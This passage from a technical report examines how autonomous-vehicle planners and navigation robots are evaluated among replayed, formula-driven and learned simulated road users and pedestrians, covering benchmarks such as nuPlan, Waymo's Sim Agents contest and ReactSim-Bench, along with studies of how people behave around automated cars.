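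In one scene, the planner waited for the car behind to move slightly before setting off. That car had moved in the log, probably because the human driver in front was setting off, and the replay reproduced the movement. On a real road, the driver behind would be waiting for the planner to move. As with the network that received a human's speed readings, the recording contains traces of the decision that the program is supposed to make.

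The figure of 124 is still a poor estimate of how often the planner would get stuck in real traffic. Like the planner, SimNet learned by imitation from the same recordings, with the same kind of network, and Bergamini and colleagues confirmed that its drivers make the same mistake. At a green light, the planner may be waiting for simulated neighbors that are waiting for it. Real people in the next lane would go when the light changed, which might prompt the planner to move. SimNet therefore revealed a fault that replay had hidden, but probably exaggerated how often it would matter.

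The count of two rear collisions may be too low, because real drivers sometimes look away or assume that the car ahead will go when the light turns green.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

A formula cannot pick up bad habits from recordings. nuPlan's reactive cars use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which the physicists Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published in 2000. It calculates a car's acceleration from its speed *v*, the gap *s* to the vehicle ahead, and the speed *Δv* at which that gap is closing:

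acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the driver's desired speed, *a* the maximum acceleration and *b* a comfortable braking rate. The desired distance to the vehicle ahead, s\*, is the sum of a minimum gap s₀, the distance covered in a time T, and an extra margin when the car is closing in. On an empty road the last term in the first formula vanishes and the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. When the actual gap is much smaller than s\*, that term dominates and the car brakes.

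Plausible values for city traffic are a = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s², s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 s and v₀ = 17 m/s. With these values, a car travelling at 15 m/s, 30 m behind another at the same speed, has a desired gap of 24.5 m and slows gently, at 0.3 m/s². If the front car has slowed to 11 m/s, the desired gap grows to 46 m and the follower brakes at 1.9 m/s².

nuPlan's reactive cars start with the position and speed that they had in the log, and from then on the formula controls them. People often follow more closely than the formula prefers. If the car in the example starts only 12 m behind, it immediately brakes at 3.8 m/s², although the driver in front has done nothing. The formula also has no reaction time, so the car never responds late.

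In another respect, IDM cars are less responsive than people. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) points out that they follow only the vehicle ahead and cannot react to one in the next lane. If an agent edges toward a gap to signal that it wants room, the IDM cars beside it do not respond. The paper argues that such passive traffic can hide a planner's weaknesses and bias rankings.

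Karnchanachari and colleagues adopted the formula to reduce false collisions and let scenes run longer. They considered pedestrians and cyclists often uncooperative, and even in this mode both follow their recorded movements, so a pedestrian steps off the curb at the same moment no matter how the agent approaches. Comparing a planner's scores in the two modes can therefore show only how it performs when the other cars behave differently.

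### Different drivers, different rankings

In 2025, two groups tested nuPlan planners among simulated drivers trained on recordings. On the same set of scenes, one group found that learned planners performed best, while the other found that planners built on a formula did.

*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which generates paths by refining random noise step by step. The model controls only the road users most likely to interact with the agent, chosen by their distance, relative speed and direction. The others replay the log. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead controls the traffic with SMART, the imitator of recorded drivers described earlier as a planner. SMART predicts a driver's next short movement much as a language model predicts the next word.

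The table gives scores out of 100 on Test14-hard, a set of difficult nuPlan scenes. The scores for replayed, IDM and SMART traffic come from *Driving is a Game*. Peng and colleagues' own IDM scores for these planners are within 4 points of these.

| Planner | Method | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic | nuPlan-R traffic | SMART traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 76 | 69 | 76 | 63 |
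| PlanTF | Learned | 70 | 62 | 73 | 58 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Formula with a learned addition | 66 | 76 | 67 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Formula | 65 | 75 | 67 | 74 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 50 | 56 | 38 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 43 | 39 | 46 | 41 |

In IDM traffic, the two PDM planners score highest. In nuPlan-R traffic, Diffusion Planner and PlanTF beat them by 6 to 8 points, but in SMART traffic the PDM planners lead again by at least 9. The absolute scores should be interpreted with some care, because the scenes in Test14-hard were selected for PDM-Closed's poor performance on them.

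Peng and colleagues conclude that learned planners interact better with others, and that the simple IDM traffic had hidden this. The SMART results do not support this conclusion, because three of the four learned planners in the table scored lower with SMART than with IDM.

A different explanation is that nuPlan-R traffic stays close to the log. The six planners rank in the same order in nuPlan-R traffic as they do under replay. The human's recorded path, again entered as if it were a planner, scores 86 in nuPlan-R traffic. According to *Plan-R1* (2025), it also scores 86 under replay, but only 69 among IDM cars. Good simulated drivers should stay close to the log when the tested car does, because that is what the real drivers did. But if they also stay close to it when the tested car does something new, the test favors planners that imitate the recorded human.

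Peng and colleagues' simulated drivers resemble the recorded ones more closely than IDM cars do, for instance in how often they come within a few seconds of a collision. But this comparison with the log does not establish that they react realistically to a car that departs from it. A better check would test the simulated drivers with such a car, as *ReactSim-Bench* does in 2,636 scenes.

The choice of traffic matters even more when the agent needs another car to let it in. *Driving is a Game* compares two planners on 30 hand-built lane-change scenes, with both choosing from the same candidate paths. SPDM assumes that other cars will hold their speed. BIBeR, the paper's own planner, estimates how they would respond to each path and adjusts its preferences, repeating both steps for ten rounds. Among IDM cars, SPDM scored 84 and BIBeR 81. With SMART traffic, SPDM fell to 63 and BIBeR to 70.

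This weakly suggests that reasoning about other people's reactions helps only among drivers who react like humans. With 30 scenes, one complete failure lowers the score by 3.3 points, so BIBeR's lead is equivalent to about two scenes.

The researchers also built a version of BIBeR for replayed and IDM traffic. It first discards candidate paths that would be unsafe if everyone held their speed, because IDM cars behave more like that than like a learned model's predictions. This version scored 85 on the lane changes with IDM. The adjustment is sensible for the benchmark, but it shows that developers can tune a planner to how the simulated cars drive.

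### Waymo's reconstructed crashes

Waymo also used a fixed script for the other driver in a much more dangerous setting, simulations of fatal crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An engineering firm reconstructed the movements of those involved from police reports, photographs and other evidence, without knowing what the reconstructions were for or that Waymo would use them.

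The researchers had 72 crashes left after excluding those that lacked records or did not suit the software, such as crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 mph. They replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software. In 52 simulations, it replaced the *initiator*, the driver who made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light. In 39, it replaced the *responder*, who had to deal with that move.

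An ordinary replay would have made many of the responder tests too easy. Suppose the original driver was doing 65 mph in a 45 mph zone when another car crossed his path. Waymo's software keeps to the limit, so it would take 3 s longer to cover the last 200 m, and the other car would be gone when it arrived. The software would pass the test without having to avoid anything.

To prevent this, the researchers adjusted the timing in several steps:

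1. They worked out how each vehicle was moving before anyone tried to avoid the crash.
2. They extended both paths as if neither driver had noticed the other.
3. They timed the Waymo car so that, driving in its normal way, it would reach the point of collision together with the other vehicle.
4. They started it far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle, and let the software drive.

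The other party took no evasive action, even if the real person had braked or swerved. Replay would at least have kept the real person's reaction.

As the initiator, the software avoided all 52 crashes. As the responder, it avoided 32 of 39, reduced the severity of 4 and left 3 unchanged. These counts use the worst result from five runs of each simulation. In 20 of the 32 avoided crashes, the software did not need to brake hard or steer sharply. In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Waymo's public summary, *Replaying real life* (2021), makes an exception for such crashes and reports that the software avoided or mitigated 100% of the others.

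In many of the initiator tests, the other party's reactions hardly matter because, for example, a car that stops at the red light never gets in the way of the crossing traffic. For the responder tests, Scanlon and colleagues call it generally conservative to assume an unresponsive driver, since people often try to avoid a crash, which would help the software. That is reasonable, but people can also make things worse. The software avoided one head-on crash by moving to the right within its lane, which might fail if a startled oncoming driver swerved toward the same side of the road.

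The three rear collisions also differ from the false alarms in Lyft's test. In an ordinary log, the follower kept going because the car ahead did too. In Chandler, the following drivers hit the vehicle in front of them, so a simulation in which the follower fails to stop is close to what happened.

The original drivers are a low standard because some may have been drunk, tired or distracted. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter one, a model called NIEON that represents a sober driver watching the road. In 16 conflicts, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON reduced it by 84%. The simulations left out crashes in which the responder was hit from behind.

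Neither study can cover crashes that only an automated car would cause, such as a driver running into a car that braked for a shadow, because logs of human crashes don't contain them. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not represent the crashes a widely deployed system would have.

### How far a replay can be trusted

*DriveE2E* replays recorded traffic because the movements are real, identical for every agent, and free of errors from a traffic model. It recreates 800 scenes that roadside cameras filmed at 15 junctions in Beijing. *DriveE2E* argues that making everyone react at such busy junctions would be impractical, and that reactive models are still immature and can become unstable in dense traffic.

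Chang, Hu and colleagues (2022) observed this instability in *Analyzing and Enhancing Closed-loop Stability in Reactive Simulation*, where they let a network that predicts drivers' movements control a car at a roundabout. After a few steps, the car could easily leave the road or start to jerk, because each small error became part of the input for the next prediction. Simulated drivers are thus subject to the same compounding errors as the planners they are meant to test.

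People respond to each other most at busy junctions. In *DriveE2E*, UniAD succeeded in every scene that required stopping at a red light, but in only 41% of those where it competed with other vehicles. Some of that difference must come from harder driving, and some may come from failures that happened only because the replayed vehicles couldn't react to the car. *DriveE2E* acknowledges this problem and describes plans to add road users who react.

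*DriveMLP* uses replay for training and is more specific about its limits. At every step, the program earns a reward for staying close to the human's recorded position and speed:

reward = w × exp(−α × d/m) + (1 − w) × exp(−β × speed difference)

Here *d* is the distance from the recorded position, *m* is how far the human travelled in that step, and *w*, α and β are constants. Dividing by *m* means that the same deviation lowers the reward less at high speed. Training runs end with a penalty when the car leaves the road, touches another road user or strays too far from the human's path, because that path is a sensible standard only near the recorded drive. Since a replayed vehicle behind the car can cause that contact, the penalty also trains the program not to fall behind the human's pace.

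A program trained this way can still cope with some reactive traffic. On the 1,118 nuPlan scenes, it scored 90 among replayed cars and 87 among IDM cars. Diffusion Planner, which learned by copying recorded drives, fell from 90 to 83. A network identical to DriveMLP's, but trained by simple copying, fell from 54 to 32. *CaRL* (2025) reports a similarly small drop, from 91.3 to 90.6, for a planner that learned by trial and error. Practice in controlling the car apparently makes a planner less dependent on cues from recorded traffic. It is unknown whether such practice also helps among people, because the reactive cars in both comparisons followed the IDM.

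Replay is a fair test until the agent's driving would give someone a reason to respond differently, and how soon that happens depends on how the agent departs from the recorded driving. In the earlier example, the follower is 12 m behind. If the agent drives 0.2 m/s slower than the human did, the gap shrinks by 3 m in 15 s, which many drivers would tolerate. At 1 m/s slower, it shrinks by 5 m in 5 s, and a real driver would probably have eased off by then. If the agent brakes hard, the replay is realistic only for the second or so that a person needs to react. If the agent needs another driver to make room, replay is of little use from the start.

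One compromise is to replay recorded traffic first and model reactions only where they seem to matter. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo simulated what its cars would have done if a safety driver had not taken over. Waymo first checked whether the simulated car overlapped with anyone's recorded position, then simulated other people's behavior if needed. This can remove false collisions in which a recorded driver behind the simulated car fails to brake. It would miss cases where the simulated car avoids a collision only because a recorded driver happened to make room, since there would be no overlap to investigate.

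A tester could also use the cutoff from *DriveMLP* and ignore everything that happens after the agent strays too far from the recorded drive. The remaining evidence would be more reliable, but the agents that drive least like the recorded human would have the least of it.

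## Simulated drivers learned from recordings

Replayed drivers never respond to the agent, and drivers controlled by a formula respond in very few ways. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes replayed drivers as too aggressive, because nothing can make them change course, and formula-driven ones as too quick to give way. (Replayed drivers can also be too polite, like the one who happened to brake in the side-road example.) The main proposed remedy is to train a neural network on recorded traffic and let it drive the other cars.

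### How a learned driver moves

SMART, the imitator of recorded drivers described earlier, moves its simulated cars in short rounds that work roughly like this:

1. The network receives the map and everyone's recent positions.
2. For each road user, it gives a probability to every movement in a fixed list, such as going straight at a steady speed or slowing while bearing left.
3. The simulator draws one movement for each road user according to those probabilities and carries it out.
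4. The new positions become part of the recent past, and the next round begins.

Training adjusts the network so that it gives a high probability to whatever the recorded driver did. If 70% of recorded drivers in a situation braked gently, 25% held their speed and 5% braked hard, a well-trained model produces those movements in about the same proportions. Two runs of the same scene can therefore turn out differently. *BehaviorGPT* (2024), a similar model, simulates up to 128 road users for 80 steps of a tenth of a second each.

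The simulated drivers can respond to the agent because its latest movement is part of the input in every round, but they may not respond well. The drivers in the training scenes could see each other, so their movements fitted together. When an agent does something that the recorded driver did not, the input may be a combination of movements unlike any in the network's training data.

### Scoring likeness to the log

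Waymo's Sim Agents contest is the best-known test of such models. Entrants receive 1.1 s of a recorded scene and simulate the next 8 s 32 times. Waymo compares the simulations with the recording on nine measurements. Four cover motion (such as speed and acceleration), three cover spacing and collisions, and two cover the car's position relative to the road's edge. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) notes that unrealistic drivers may follow too closely or leave unnaturally large gaps, and the spacing measurements are meant to detect both.

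For each measurement, the scoring program sorts the simulated values into bins and checks how common the recorded values are among them:

score = exp(average over time of log P(recorded value))

P is the share of simulated values in the same bin as the recorded one. Suppose a recorded car spent half its time at about 10 m/s and half at about 12 m/s. If 40% of the simulated values fall in the first bin and 10% in the second, the score is √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2. An exact copy of the log would score only √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, because the score does not depend on when each speed occurred. The overall score is a weighted average of the nine scores, in which collisions and leaving the road originally counted double.

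These are some of the scores from 2023. Wayformer is a network that predicts road users' movements, and MVTE won the contest.

| Simulated drivers | Score |
|---|---|
| Move at random | 0.155 |
| Hold their last speed and direction | 0.287 |
| Wayformer, with a new plan every 0.1 s | 0.338 |
| Wayformer, with a new plan every 0.5 s | 0.575 |
| MVTE | 0.645 |
| Copy the log | 0.722 |

Montali and colleagues treat the last figure, the best score in the table, as a practical upper limit. But the drivers that got this score were replaying the log, so they were the only ones in the table certain not to react to anything new.

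The contest rules require one model for the tested car and a separate one for the other road users, so that a different driving program could later take over the tested car. During the contest, however, the entrant supplies both models. If the entrant's software predicts that the tested car will wait at a junction, it can also make the car wait, so the simulated drivers seldom encounter unexpected behavior. Montali and colleagues recognized this problem and suggested testing entries with a driving program that the entrant does not control.

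The two Wayformer rows show a further side effect, which is that drivers who replan less often stay closer to the log because each new prediction adds a small error. MTR+++, which finished behind only the winning team's two entries, replanned once every 2 s. A car at 15 m/s travels 30 m in that time without responding to anything. In the earlier braking example, a 2 s delay would use up 8 m of the 12 m gap. Waymo's rules limit how rarely a model may replan, but the score can still favor drivers who check on the agent less often.

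Collisions are also difficult to score. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, a critique of the contest, Cornelisse notes that collisions and leaving the road now make up half of the score. She took recorded drives and deleted every instance of either. The result scored 0.72, well below an exact copy of the log, and would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. In her sample, 4.2% of recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% left the road. She attributes the collisions almost entirely to labeling errors, which the score counts as human behavior.

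Cornelisse focuses mainly on programs meant to drive well. Simulated traffic can also be too careful, because real drivers are sometimes distracted and do crash. Some entrants designed their software to discard simulations with collisions. Montali and colleagues warn that this can remove crashes the tested car caused, which would make a bad driving program look safe.

### Cars that depart from the log

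*ReactSim-Bench* takes the tested car out of the traffic model's control. Its makers gave the car a new path in each scene, which they produced in four stages:

1. They selected nuPlan scenes in which other vehicles were near enough to interact with the car.
2. They ran Diffusion Planner, one of the learned planners tested earlier, 16 times in each scene, without route information and with extra randomness.
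3. A program discarded paths that stayed close to the log, left the road or were physically impossible. It also discarded those that put no pressure on anyone, and those that ran into a stationary or slow vehicle.
4. People checked the remaining paths and kept at most one per scene.

This produced 2,636 departures from the log. In 937 of them, the car mainly changes its speed; in 900, its sideways position; and in 799, its direction. In one scene, the car joins a main road from a ramp earlier than it did in the log, so the driver behind has to slow down.

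When the researchers replayed the other road users, the car collided with at least one of them in 83% of scenes and came within half a second of a collision in 98%. The rates are high because the researchers chose paths that conflict with the recorded traffic. These rates show that the scenes require the other road users to react, but they do not measure how often replay fails in ordinary testing.

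The researchers then let six learned models control the other road users, replanning every half second. They counted a collision only if the simulated driver was at fault, for example because the front of the driver's car hit the tested car. Replay produced 0.98 such collisions per scene. The table shows the same count for the learned models, and their results when they also controlled the tested car.

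| Model | Average distance from log, controlling every car | Collisions per scene, controlling every car | Collisions per scene, tested car departs from log |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.0095 | 0.143 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.0125 | 0.142 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.0099 | 0.141 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.0819 | 0.228 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.2527 | 0.620 |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.0781 | 0.146 |

SMART's drivers avoid about 86% of the collisions that occur under replay, so they do react. But they still hit the departing car 11 times as often as they hit a car that SMART controls.

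Some of that increase comes from harder scenes, because the researchers chose the new paths to cause conflict. The path is also fixed in advance, so the tested car never brakes or gives way. This reverses the usual replay setup, since only the other drivers can react. A real driving program might have avoided some of the collisions by slowing down.

### Why likeness did not bring better reactions

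CATK is SMART with further training to keep its simulated cars close to the log. When each model controlled every car, the extra training cut collisions from about 33 to 25 across the whole test. When the tested car departed from the log, SMART had about 374 collisions and CATK 376. *ReactSim-Bench* describes CATK as slightly worse at reacting, but a difference of two collisions doesn't support that. The result does suggest that training SMART to stay closer to the log didn't noticeably improve its reactions.

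MTR provides stronger evidence. Its cars end up three times as far from the log as SMART's but have only about ten more collisions with the departing car, though they have more near misses (0.58 per scene compared with 0.40). CTG's cars stay closer to the log than MTR's but hit the departing car four times as often. Across the six models, closeness to the log and avoidance of collisions have a rank correlation of 0.6. Closeness to the log may therefore be somewhat useful as a guide, but six models are too few to say how useful.

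One likely reason is that drivers mostly carry on as they were, so a model can match most of a recording by continuing each car's movement and making little use of what others on the road do. This works until someone does something unexpected. The failures the researchers examined fit this explanation. In the ramp scene, CTG's driver stayed close to the recorded path and hit the merging car. CATK's driver slowed down, but not enough, while TrajTok's braked in time.

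Replanning also has a different effect when the tested car is independent. In the contest, frequent replanning mainly adds errors. In *ReactSim-Bench*, it gives the simulated drivers more chances to respond to what the car is actually doing, and replanning more than once a second generally improved their reactions. The replanning rate that best matches the log can therefore be a poor one for testing an agent.

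### Avoiding a collision too easily

A collision count can show whether simulated drivers react, but not whether they react as people would. No human driver faced any of the 2,636 departures, so there are no human responses for comparison. Some people would probably have hit the car, so the realistic number of collisions is above zero, but nobody knows by how much. As Montali and colleagues point out, a model can reach zero collisions by keeping its cars still.

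The side-road example, in which the agent pulls out in front of another car, shows how much a realistic reaction matters. A simulated driver who responds instantly can avoid a collision by braking fairly gently, at 2.4 m/s². A person who takes one second to respond has to brake at 6.7 m/s². If both brake hard enough, the collision count is the same, even though only the person faced an emergency.

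Simulated cars may also move in ways that real ones can't. In *ReactSim-Bench*, SMART's cars sped up or slowed down by more than 6 m/s² in 9.7% of steps, compared with 0.16% for the recorded cars. Much of this may be jitter from SMART's fixed list of movements, because the rate falls to 3.2% for TrajTok, which uses an improved list. Whatever the cause, a car that can change speed so abruptly can escape situations in which a real driver would crash.

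An agent that pushes in would do well among such simulated drivers. To learn whether it would do as well among people, researchers have to watch people around automated cars.

### How people behave around automated cars

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used public recordings that Waymo's automated cars made in ordinary traffic. They found 706 cases in which a driver cut in ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 in which a driver cut in ahead of another human driver nearby. The median gap was 7.58 m ahead of the Waymo car and 9.57 m ahead of the human drivers. In cases where the car behind was going 40 to 65 km/h, the gaps were 7.51 m and 9.25 m.

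The shortest gaps show the opposite pattern. Drivers left less than 5 m in 9% of the Waymo cases and 14% of the others.

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the shorter median. Drivers may be exploiting a car they know will yield, or they may trust it to brake smoothly. The researchers think the speed of the cars cutting in supports the first explanation. Those cars were typically 7 km/h faster than the Waymo car, compared with 4 km/h faster when they cut in front of a human driver.

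But a driver who is moving faster than the car behind can safely accept a smaller gap, and in 91% of the Waymo cases the gap was not closing. The pattern could also arise because Waymo's cars drive more slowly than the traffic around them or, as the researchers acknowledge, because they leave larger gaps for others to enter.

Whether a traffic model can reproduce how people respond to an automated car depends on what they are responding to. If it is the car's lower speeds and larger gaps, a model trained on human traffic could in principle reproduce their behavior, because some human drivers also go slowly and leave room. But recordings of human drivers contain no examples of people responding to the knowledge that a car is automated, so a model could not learn that response from them.

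Most of the research on following distance suggests that people follow automated cars more closely. Alhuraish and colleagues report that Wen, He and colleagues (2022) found shorter time gaps behind automated cars in Waymo's recordings, and that Rahmati and colleagues (2019) found the same behind a specially equipped automated car. In a field experiment by Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), drivers who interacted with an automated car followed more closely and accepted smaller gaps in traffic.

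In another field experiment, however, drivers' responses to the automated car in front depended on how much they trusted it rather than on how it drove, as *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow of human driven vehicles* (2022) summarizes it. If that is right, a single average following distance hides differences between people, and that average may shift as public trust changes. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) links drivers' following margins in a simulator to the share of trucks that are automated, so the number of automated vehicles may matter too.

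For pedestrians, the main argument is theoretical. Adam Millard-Ball, in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), used game theory to argue that if a car always yields, the best choice for people nearby is always to go first. Suppose that crossing now saves a pedestrian a benefit *b*, that being hit would cost her *c*, and that the driver fails to stop with probability *p*. She gains by crossing if

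b > p × c.

With a human driver, *p* is small but *c* is enormous, so a pedestrian usually waits. If she is sure the car will stop, *p* is zero and she gains by crossing whenever it saves any time. Simulated pedestrians trained on human traffic would still wait at the curb, so a very cautious agent could make good progress in the simulation but get stuck at a busy crossing once real pedestrians had learned that it will stop.

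How much people bully a self-driving car also depends on how the car responds. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a virtual self-driving car that punishes drivers who bully it. The punishment is designed to be severe enough to deter them with as little loss to the car as possible. In an experiment with human participants, it discouraged bullying. The same people can therefore treat two equally automated agents differently.

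### A planner that relies on people's reactions

Most planners predict where other drivers will go and try to keep out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built one that chooses its actions for the effect they will have on a human driver. It solves two problems, one inside the other:

car's plan = the u_R that maximizes R_R(x, u_R, u_H\*)

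u_H\* = the u_H that maximizes R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

Here *x* is the state of the road, u_R is what the car does and u_H is what the person does. R_R and R_H measure how good the outcome is for the car and for the person. The second line gives the person's predicted best response to a given plan, and the first gives the plan with the best outcome for the car, given that response.

R_H is a weighted sum of things drivers care about, such as their distance from other cars and from the edge of the road. Sadigh (2020) explains in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* that the researchers learned the weights from people's driving in a simulator. They assumed the probability of an action is proportional to exp(R_H), which implies that people usually make good choices but sometimes make poor ones.

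This planner merges ahead of the driver and relies on her braking, whereas a planner that treats her as a moving obstacle merges behind her. It also blocks two lanes to get a driver to move into a third, and backs up slightly at a junction to get the other driver to go first. These tactics emerged from the two formulas without anyone programming them.

The researchers then had people drive the other car in a simulator and concluded that the planner could change their driving in the intended ways. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* that such a planner is also more efficient than one that treats people as moving obstacles.

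A later version, in Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues' *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, learns about the driver during the encounter. The car edges into her lane to test her driving style, which worked significantly better than just watching her. If she turns out to be distracted, the car does not merge ahead of her.

Replay could not test this planner fairly. A recorded driver would not brake for the merge, so a maneuver that works on people could end in a crash in replay. A simulation that used the planner's own model of drivers could make the planner look too good, because the simulated driver would respond exactly as predicted, even if no real person would. The experiment with human drivers could show that a prediction was wrong.

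### When the influence wears off

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested a planner of this kind on people who met it repeatedly. Its goal was to slow the human driver without a collision. Ten people drove against it in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Another 45 took part online, watching the start of each encounter and then choosing from a menu whether to yield or pass. Everyone had 12 encounters on a highway, 12 at a junction and 12 at a roundabout.

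At first the car often got people to yield. By the last encounter, online participants were passing it significantly more often on the highway and at the junction. At the roundabout, they had rarely yielded from the start. The ten drivers got significantly farther along the road in all three settings than they had in their first encounters. According to Sagheb and colleagues, the online participants had learned to ignore the car, and the drivers had learned to anticipate and avoid it.

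The drivers had practiced without the automated car until they reached expert scores, so the change is unlikely to come from getting better at the simulator in general. But ten drivers is a small sample, and people who risk only points may be bolder than people who risk a crash. The experiment therefore gives good reason to expect drivers to adapt on real roads, but it is a poor guide to how fast they would.

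Sagheb and colleagues model a driver as having a current strategy *z*, such as driving defensively, and a rule φ by which that strategy changes in response to the car. Both can change, whereas earlier planners kept φ fixed and so predicted that the fortieth merge would work as well as the first. In the terms used earlier, a change in *z* during an encounter is a reaction, and a change in φ is adaptation, like the change in Lucas's θ when a government adopts a new policy.

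The researchers also built a planner that accounts for changes in φ. In another experiment, 20 people drove alongside it in a simulator. Over more than 25 encounters, it kept its influence better than the earlier methods did.

The recordings behind most learned traffic models can't show how one person's driving habits change from week to week. A scene in Waymo's collection lasts 9.1 seconds, and nothing in it identifies a driver who has met the same car before. More scenes of this kind would only give a better picture of how people react at a given moment.

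### Predicting reactions to a new agent

What a person does may depend on how the agent moves, what she takes it to be and what she has learned about it:

P(response | movement, kind of agent, experience with it).

A model trained on human traffic estimates this probability for human drivers, with whom people have years of experience. The estimate is most likely to carry over to a new agent when people's reactions depend much more on the movement than on who made it. If the car ahead brakes, for example, the driver behind has to slow down whoever or whatever is driving it. The estimate is less reliable when people act on a guess about what the agent will do next, as they do when they cut in, cross the road or decide who goes first at a junction.

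Recordings made by automated cars can supply some of the missing data on how people drive around them. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend adjusting traffic simulators to match the shorter gaps that drivers leave ahead of automated cars. This should make a simulation of Waymo's cars more accurate, at least for the way they drove when the recordings were made. The same adjustment may not suit an agent that defends its place in the lane, because drivers might learn to leave that agent more room.

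Testers can still use a learned model if they vary the assumptions they can't check. For example, they could run the same agent among drivers who cut in at 10 m, 7.5 m or 5 m, or who take between half a second and two seconds to respond. If the agent copes in every version, it matters less which one is true. If it passes some and fails others, the testers know which human reaction to measure in a live test.

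## Robots tested among recorded pedestrians and recorded hands

Testing a small robot at walking pace among real people is much less dangerous than testing a car. Robotics researchers have therefore been able to test similar methods among both recorded and real people, and comparing the results gives some idea of what the recordings miss.

### Pedestrians filmed without a robot

*SocNavBench* (Biswas, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that sends a robot through filmed crowds. Its 33 episodes were chosen from two widely used collections of pedestrian recordings, ETH and UCY. Each episode lasts up to a minute and has 44 pedestrians on average. The robot has to reach a goal among the replayed pedestrians, for instance by going from a building exit to the end of a sidewalk.

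There was no robot in the original scenes. Biswas and colleagues assume that the filmed paths are the ones people prefer, so a well-behaved robot should not make anyone leave them. The simulator estimates how much a robot would disturb people from two measurements:

- *Closest-pedestrian distance* is the distance from the robot to the nearest person.
- *Time to collision* is how long it would take the robot and a pedestrian to collide if both kept their present speed and direction.

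If a robot and a pedestrian 3.3 m apart move straight toward each other at 1 m/s and 1.2 m/s, the time to collision is 1.5 s. If the robot instead follows 1 m behind her at the same speed, it is closer but will never hit her, so the simulator records its maximum time of 10 s. Distance and time to collision together can distinguish a robot that follows people from one that cuts them off.

The film shows exactly where people walked with no robot present. To know how much a robot disturbs them, a tester also needs their paths with the robot there. Time to collision is only a substitute for measuring that disturbance. A pedestrian with 1.5 s to spare might take half a step sideways, stop, or come closer to look, and the replay gives the same time to collision in all three cases.

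Biswas and colleagues compared three navigation methods with a baseline that ignores pedestrians. Social Forces models the robot as pulled toward its goal and pushed away from people and obstacles. ORCA was designed for groups in which everyone shares the work of avoiding collisions. SA-CADRL learned by trial and error to avoid collisions cooperatively.

| Method | Successful episodes, out of 33 | Episodes with a collision | Average time to goal |
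|---|---|---|---|
| Social Forces | 32 | 0 | 15.9 s |
| ORCA | 24 | 8 | 22.1 s |
| SA-CADRL | 18 | 14 | 15.1 s |
| Baseline | 9 | 23 | 16.1 s |

The most cautious method, Social Forces, did best. It took wide curves around people but moved at nearly full speed, so its caution added little time.

The two cooperative methods, ORCA and SA-CADRL, were at a disadvantage because the recorded pedestrians did not cooperate with them. Biswas and colleagues had to change ORCA's settings so that the robot did all the avoiding. SA-CADRL would often stop and turn away from a pedestrian, but it didn't get out of the way if she kept coming. A real pedestrian would usually walk around a stationary robot, so some of SA-CADRL's collisions probably wouldn't have happened with real people. Another possible cause, suggested by Biswas and colleagues, is that the crowds were unlike those SA-CADRL was trained on.

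They defend their assumption for large, busy spaces, where it is rude for a robot to cut through a stream of people. It also suits a hospital laundry robot, which should give way to nurses and wheelchair users even to its own disadvantage. They accept that it fails in a supermarket aisle, where someone walking down the middle will normally move over to let another person pass, and there is nothing wrong with a robot prompting her to do so.

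### Why a cautious robot can freeze

Some planners assume, as a replay does, that people will not respond to the robot. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) called the result the *freezing robot problem*. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours.

Many researchers blamed uncertainty. The further ahead a planner predicts, the larger the area each person might occupy, until these areas cover the whole floor. But Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that even perfect prediction would not solve the problem. If the planner knows exactly where everyone will walk, the cost of a route is

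cost = c(robot's path, person 1's path, …, person n's path),

where *c* increases with the length of the robot's path and with collisions. The planner can change only the robot's path. Each additional person takes up more of the floor, so the cost of the best remaining route can only stay the same or rise. In a dense enough crowd, no acceptable route remains. People still cross such crowds because they make room for each other.

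Trautman's argument applies directly to a replay, in which everyone's path really is fixed. Freezing may be a robot's best choice in a replayed crowd, even if it would be a poor choice among real people.

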